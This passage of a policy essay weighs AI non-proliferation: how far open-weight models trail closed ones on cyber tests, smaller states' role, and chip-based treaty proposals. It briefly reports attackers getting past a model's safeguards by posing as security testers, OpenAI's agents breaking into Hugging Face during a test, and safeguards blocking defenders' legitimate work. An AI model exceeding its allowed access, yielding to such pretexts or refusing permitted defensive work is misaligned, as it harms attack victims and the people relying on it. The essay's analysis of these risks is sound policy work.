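Better security at the laboratory would not change that. If nobody published an equivalent model, the wait would rise to nine months. If a smaller state would train and publish its own version after 30 months, stopping that state would gain no time until the great powers had closed all the faster routes. The numbers are invented, but their order is realistic, because smaller states are well behind the companies that already publish their weights.

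### How long the delay lasts

Researchers measure the delay by taking the best open-weight model, finding the first closed model to reach the same score, and counting the months between their releases. The results depend on what the tests cover.

| Published | Source | What the tests cover | Open-weight models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall capability | About 3 months |
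| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI concluded in July that the gap in cyber abilities had narrowed. Barry's later figure, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, doesn't show the gap narrowing further, and because it comes from different tests, it doesn't show the gap widening either. About half a year is a reasonable summary of both findings.

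AI models can become much more capable within half a year. One of AISI's tests simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 a month earlier and 28.5 for the leading American models. The results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and the American government's testing centre. The two agencies judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it a way in.

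The best closed models have since moved well beyond that. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a much better defended simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and an error in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so if open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities between January and April 2027. That gap is far from certain to hold, since AISI warned in July that the past gap didn't show whether open developers would match the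 latest jumps.

### Where smaller states matter

Smaller states can still help or hinder rogue actors without training a frontier model themselves.

Some smaller states host data centres. A criminal who has downloaded a model can rent chips in Malaysia or the UAE as easily as in Virginia, unless the data centre checks its customers. Other smaller states are transit points for chips. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and secretly sends them on to China. China is a great power, but a smuggler could use the same method to supply North Korea.

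North Korea also shows that a smaller state can itself be the rogue actor. It has stolen billions of dollars, including cryptocurrency, through hacking, and it could use a downloaded model to steal more. Stopping it from training its own frontier model would hardly affect its ability to do so.

Smaller states could also sell models with weak safeguards. Most customers who run Mistral's Large 4 on their own machines for security work have legitimate reasons, but Mistral can't supervise them. For now, Chinese companies publish stronger models, so few criminals would need a French one. If the United States and China adopted common safeguards, as Chan proposes, and Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, a developer in France or the UAE might become criminals' best remaining source. The great powers would then have a good reason to ask smaller states to accept the same safeguards,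 but would not need to stop those states from building models.

Replying to Chan, the Chinese scholar Qi Haotian argues that the worst risks arise where dangerous tools are available and law enforcement is weak. Many poorer countries are especially exposed to AI-assisted crime and lack the regulators and police to deal with it. He therefore wants the United States and China to help those countries strengthen their defences, and warns against excluding them from the technology.

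### What harm has AI done so far?

Cybercrime provides the clearest cases. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about thirty targets and broken into a few of them. The attackers got round the safeguards partly by posing as security testers. In both cases, the model was American and the users had ordinary access to it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports separate, more recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but doesn't identify the attackers or the models they used.

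It is less clear how much worse open-weight models have made things. In October 2026 so many people disclosed serious flaws in widely used software that some began to call the month "Black October". A few weeks earlier, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had alarmed governments in April, had leaked. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of new harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this but admits to being nervous. He notes that after finding a flaw, an attacker still needs several things to go right, such as luring victims to a particular website. Disclosures are also a poor measure of harm, because many come from defenders fixing the flaws.

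For biological weapons, the best evidence is a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people who could use language models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 who could not use them (6.6 percent).

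The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not enable most beginners to do a virologist's laboratory work. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because so few people in either group finished. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a nine-percentage-point drop in the success rate to a six-point rise, which would nearly double it. The group with the models also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some models already beat experts on written virology tests, but the trial suggests that high scores on such tests don't translate easily into success in the laboratory. Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026, or with trained biologists, who may have more to gain.

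### Limiting access or strengthening defences

Some critics think governments should spend less effort on keeping AI from rogue actors and more on making attacks fail. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 that non-proliferation is the wrong approach to misuse. She reasoned that as models become cheaper, governments would have to monitor more and more ordinary computing to keep a given ability from rogue actors. She would instead treat the time between an ability's first appearance and its general availability as an "adaptation buffer" in which defenders can prepare.

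The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also prefer resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that non-proliferation is brittle because it can fail if a single capable developer refuses to cooperate, and that it concentrates power in the few organisations allowed to build the technology. They also doubt that safeguards inside a model can do much. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can block a fraudulent email whichever model wrote it.

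Security agencies seem to be moving towards this view. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), writing for Lawfare, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think strong hacking abilities can be kept in friendly hands.

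Open-weight models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, The Next Web reports. Safeguards on Anthropic's models had blocked some of the investigators' work because it looked like an attack, according to CBS News. Also in July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to ban open weights.

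The reply is that some attacks are much easier to launch than to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it mainly helps defenders, but not if it mainly helps attackers and could cause a catastrophe. An attacker needs only one flaw, whereas the operators of a power grid have to protect the whole system, which often runs on old software that they can't switch off to update. Even a quick fix can help the attacker. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

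Toner's buffer is therefore long enough for some defences and much too short for others. A browser company can change how it distributes fixes within six months, but an electricity company probably can't replace its control systems that quickly. Vaccines are slower still. Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was extraordinarily fast. So the case for restricting access is stronger for biological weapons than for hacking, even though the evidence of harm so far is much weaker. Some biological defences also work whichever model an attacker uses. For example, Michael O'Hanlon, who contributed to the same collection as Chan, suggests screening people who want to use advanced tools for making DNA.

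Restriction and resilience can also support each other, because holding back a model gives defenders more time. Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, as Fasano and colleagues report. About five months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone. The American and Chinese governments are best placed to lengthen that interval, since the companies whose releases determine it are in their countries. But according to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models covers only certain closed ones.

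## Would smaller states accept limits, and can they limit the great powers?

Many smaller states would probably agree not to build frontier AI if they could count on using it and if the United States and China accepted limits too. Nobody has offered them those terms. Smaller states have some means of restraining the great powers, but most of those with the strongest means rely on the United States for their defence.

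### India and "nuclear apartheid"

India refused to sign the NPT in 1968 and still objects that the treaty lets some countries keep the bomb and not others. After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in a *Foreign Affairs* essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He argued that if nuclear deterrence kept Western countries safe, it could do the same for India. His title compared the treaty's fixed legal division between two classes of country to South Africa's former system of racial rule.

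Most governments disliked the inequality too, but signed anyway. They have since received much of the peaceful technology they were promised, but not the disarmament. Three review conferences in a row, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without an agreed document. The treaty remains in force, but countries without the bomb now have less reason to accept stricter inspections or other new duties.

India also shows that a large country can refuse such a bargain and still get most of the benefits. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export rules, exempted India from its main restriction. India could then buy uranium and reactors while keeping its weapons. A government with a large market might expect similar treatment if it turned down an AI treaty.

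### What an AI treaty could offer

A smaller state that promised not to train frontier models would give up something it is unlikely to achieve soon anyway. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that focused on adaptation would lose little by letting others build the models, provided it could always get access to them.

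That condition is much harder to meet for AI than for nuclear power. A country that loses its reactors can generate electricity in other ways, but one that loses its AI might have no substitute for it in its hospitals, banks and army. Small differences in access would also add up over time. If the best AI raised a country's output by an extra 1 percent a year, and the version sold abroad raised it by half as much, a country limited to the weaker version would be about 5 percent behind after ten years, which is a larger share of output than most countries spend on their armed forces.

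A reactor usually runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, and its operator can store more, so a country has time to react if its supplier cuts it off. An AI company, however, can close a foreign customer's account immediately. Smaller states could depend most safely on a copy of the model on their own chips, but the great powers would be least willing to give them this kind of access, because the supplier would have to hand over the weights, which a non-proliferation treaty is supposed to prevent.

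An AI treaty would also need something in place of the NPT's promise of disarmament. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* offers equal restraint from the start and is meant to be temporary. One condition for lifting the limits might be several years of success in making AI systems do what their developers intend. The draft also suggests a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. Smaller states would not be shut out for ever, but there would still be two classes of member, because only American and Chinese inspectors could approve mid-sized training runs.

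### Two bargains based on chips

Some proposals would offer advanced chips in return for good behaviour. The two most developed leave China out, at least at first, and rely on the United States and its allies.

#### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its title from "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed sharing civil nuclear technology under international control. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, wants member states to make three commitments.

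Each member would regulate frontier AI on its own territory to a common standard. Regulators would find the developers by watching who used the most computing power, and would test their models for dangerous abilities. The agreement would not cover models without such abilities. Countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. This could include cheaper access to models, computing power to run them, training for local staff, or cash, and each recipient could choose what suited it. Members would keep high-risk AI from non-members by controlling exports of chips, cloud computing and dangerous model weights.

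The commitments support each other. Shared benefits give members a reason to obey the rules, and export controls stop outsiders from undercutting them. The main losers would be countries that refused to regulate, while a poor country that joined might gain a good deal. But O'Keefe warns that a member could take the shared chips and weights and then leave, so the help has to stop being useful once the recipient defects. Cloud access meets that condition, unlike shared weights, but it again leaves the recipient dependent on the provider.

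#### The Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge sets out a narrower exchange in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A new international AI agency would write safety standards and check how well countries enforced them. Only countries that passed could buy large numbers of the most advanced chips. This condition copies the NPT's rule on nuclear exports.

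Belfield would introduce the agreement in stages. Six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) could start a register of every advanced chip and its owner. Auditors would later check the records at random, and engineers would add features that reveal a chip's location or stop it from working without permission. Members would not use their control of supply against uncertified countries until the last stage. The agreement would cover only about one in 400,000 of all chips made, so ordinary computing would be unaffected.

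The penalty should work quickly, since new chips soon make a stockpile of old ones uncompetitive. Belfield particularly wants to prevent "compute havens", countries that would attract AI developers with lax rules. He accepts that critics may call the scheme unfair for the same reasons they criticise the NPT, and that big importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent it. Unlike the NPT, though, it lets any country qualify by changing its laws, regardless of what it had built by a certain date.

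Belfield's proposal depends on other countries having no other way to get the chips. He expected American export controls to last because both parties supported them. Since then, the United States has loosened them for the Gulf and partly for China, without asking for certified AI safety rules in return. A government that can already buy chips has little reason to accept inspectors in exchange for them.

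#### What would bind the United States

Under either plan, American companies would formally have to meet the same standards as everyone else. But both plans punish a member by cutting off its chips, and American companies design most of those chips and own most of the computing power. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have to impose that penalty on the United States, their main ally.

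O'Keefe sees part of this problem. His plan works best when private companies build frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. He expects that making a government regulate its own AI projects will be harder, and notes that governments may go easy on companies they regard as national champions.

To restrain Washington, Belfield also suggests that the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies could build frontier models together, much as several countries helped pay for the F-35 fighter. Allies would share the costs and have a say in decisions, which he thinks would make the project safer and less open to abuse than a purely American one. But he rates a joint project as less feasible than a national or private one. He also describes chips that start a large training run only after several parties have approved it. If the Netherlands or South Korea were one of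 those parties, it could veto large American training runs, but American companies would have to build the approval requirement into their own chips.

Both schemes would restrict China, which would make no commitments unless it was admitted. Belfield would let China buy advanced chips again if inspectors could verify its assurances. O'Keefe says his plan would be seriously weakened if China built its own chip industry and did not join. Neither scheme is a plan for the two great powers to police everyone else jointly, and both would have to change a lot before China could help run them.

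### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September 2026 some smaller states set out what they wanted instead. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement at the United Nations in New York on 21 September. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has three demands:

- Companies should publish their safety procedures, test models before releasing them, and give independent experts enough access to judge the risks.
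- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has the expertise to evaluate AI.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, help to verify compliance, and bring states together when AI crosses agreed levels of capability.

The launch list has 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore, the presidents of Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Turkey, Bahrain and the UAE. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries, possibly because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed.

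The United States and China did not sign. Britain, Japan, South Korea and India are also missing from the launch list. France is missing too (Hindustan Times, 2026), although the president of the European Commission signed. Other leaders can still sign. Britain may want a different role, since Stanciuc reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

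The Call is some evidence that smaller states would accept limits. Its rules on testing would cover developers in Canada and the UAE as well as those in California. But it would not stop anyone from training a frontier model, and some of the countries with the most ambitious national projects, including France and South Korea, did not join.

The statement is not binding. As Hindustan Times points out, it doesn't create an agency or specify which capabilities would trigger action. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed it the same day (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026), but he has no power over AI companies.

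Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says the world agreement the signatories want would take years, whereas the European Union and the United States could already enforce European AI law and existing laws against hacking. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he thinks governments have lost control of the companies rather than of the technology. He would threaten executives with prison and their companies with fines in the billions.

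European law gives smaller states leverage over American and Chinese companies, because those companies want European customers. Its main weakness is that it mostly governs what they sell in Europe, so a company that trains a model in Texas and uses it only in its own laboratory has little reason to worry about it. The Call's demand for testing before release has a similar gap, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Shared incident reports would have been more useful in that case.

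### A private arrangement between two powers

The Call came a few days before Trump and Xi agreed to hold their own talks on AI. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian newspaper commentary, complains that the two leading AI powers ignored the wider call and "built a private room for themselves". It warns that a dialogue meant to keep their relations stable could become an effort to write rules for everyone else. The planned incident channel may reduce misunderstandings between Washington and Beijing, but other countries have no way to check what the two governments tell each other.

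India has kept away from most of these efforts. It did not sign the Call, and it has stayed out of China's new world AI organisation because the two governments distrust each other. The Tribune says Indian officials have consistently argued that AI rules must not freeze the gap between leading countries and the rest, which is close to Singh's complaint about the NPT. The Call's signatories tried to address that concern by saying stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI. The Tribune argues that India still has some leverage because Washington and Beijing compete for its market. It recommends that India help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before the great powers settle those terms between themselves.

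This complaint is a fair warning, but the two governments have so far agreed on very little that affects anyone else. Washington acted alone in November when it introduced the chip licences that restrict Singapore, two months after Singapore's prime minister signed the Call.

### Turning the plan round

Capri argues that building an international framework for AI safety now falls to middle powers. In late 2025, the group behind *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* went much further and proposed that middle powers form a coalition to stop every country, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence.

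Members would submit to inspections like those in MIRI's draft. They would stop selling AI hardware and software to countries outside the coalition and stop buying AI services from them. If an outsider went on to more dangerous research, all the members would together tighten export controls, then impose sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally cut the country off from their economies. They would publish the trigger for each step in advance, so that nobody could mistake their intentions and the outsider could not easily punish one member for acting.

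The plan would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Until then, joining would require almost nothing of a country and would not provoke either superpower. As the coalition grew, the disadvantages of staying out would increase. The plan's supporters hope that one superpower would eventually join to isolate the other, which would then have to follow.

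The table shows how far several groups of countries would be from those thresholds, in rough shares based on figures for 2025.

| Coalition | World output | World population |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 countries that launched the Call | 15% | 6% |
| Those 20 and the rest of the EU | 25% | 9% |
| Those 20, the rest of the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea | 33% | 12% |
| Those 20, the rest of the EU and India | 28% | 27% |

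Rich countries could easily reach the economic threshold, but they could not reach the population threshold without India or several other large developing countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. These are the countries most likely to suspect that AI controls will hold them back. The coalition would have to persuade them that giving up superintelligence was in their own interest, and probably pay them as well.

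#### Whether the superpowers would give in

Sanctions would have to hurt a superpower's economy enough to change its leaders' minds. Exports are only about a tenth of the American economy and a fifth of China's, and the coalition would buy only some of them. If American leaders believed that superintelligence was two to five years away and would give them lasting dominance, they might accept a recession to get it. Supporters of the plan concede that economic pressure may fail at that stage, so they want governments to act early.

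Washington would also pressure members one at a time. It could threaten Canada's trade or stop supplying weapons to Poland, and each government would have a reason to make a separate deal. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold the coalition together, but would also discourage countries from joining. Only governments that truly feared extinction, or permanent rule by a superpower, would be likely to resist for long.

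The plan's last resort is force. Members would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack, so they could claim a right of self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and few lawyers would say a training run qualifies. Most middle powers also have no nuclear weapons, so their threat to bomb an American or Chinese data centre would hardly be believable. Britain and France have them, but neither is likely to risk a nuclear war with the United States over a data centre.

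The nearest precedent is discouraging. In 2017, 122 countries tired of waiting for disarmament voted for a treaty banning all nuclear weapons. More than seventy have since joined it, but no nuclear-armed country has. Unlike the treaty, the AI plan includes penalties, but they would target the same governments.

#### Weapons as a cheaper substitute

A middle power that feared domination might instead seek weapons of mass destruction. A small nuclear arsenal or a biological weapon would probably cost less than a frontier AI industry, and the country wouldn't need to trust a coalition. This option would especially tempt governments that worry more about losing their independence than about human extinction.

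Forethought advises middle powers to build factories, robots and semiconductors instead of frontier AI, because these will remain useful when AI is powerful. It also advises them to maintain the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. Britain and France can do this by keeping the submarines they already have, but South Korea or Germany would have to leave the NPT. The treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and majorities in South Korean polls regularly support a national bomb. Trying to keep frontier AI in two countries could therefore lead more countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

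### What the chip makers could do

The countries that control choke points in the chip supply chain are best placed to put pressure on the great powers without force. TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands each dominate one part of that chain. If either government stopped its company's exports, the American AI industry would have serious trouble expanding. Chatham House advises other middle powers to seek similar influence by dominating one part of the AI supply chain.

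But companies would keep the chips they already had. At the recent rate of doubling every seven months, a year without new chips would leave the largest single site with

1 ÷ 2^(12/7) ≈ 0.3

or less than a third of the capacity it would otherwise have had. That is a large loss, but developers could still improve their models by finding better methods. An embargo would slow the race without ending it.

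It would also hurt the country that imposed it. About three quarters of TSMC's revenue comes from North American customers, and Taiwan depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. South Korea and Japan host American troops. Washington could also cut off ASML's supply of American-made light sources. Most of these governments also side with the United States on AI supply chains. The Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* lists Japan and India among fourteen countries in the American-led group, along with Finland and Norway, which launched the Call.

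Recent disputes suggest that a choke point helps most when its owner can withstand retaliation. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earth metals, which many high-tech products contain, and the United States suspended some of its own trade measures in the deal that followed. That autumn, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, European carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended the order giving it control within two months of issuing it.

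The chip-making countries would therefore do better to ask for something modest, such as incident reports and independent testing as conditions of sale. The Call already requests both, and they would cost American companies far less than a halt. The Netherlands has signed the Call, and so has Germany, where Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's machines. They would be much harder to ignore if Japan and South Korea joined them. This leverage may not last, because the United States is building more chip factories at home, and *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that middle powers will lose diplomatic influence as American and Chinese companies automate their economies.
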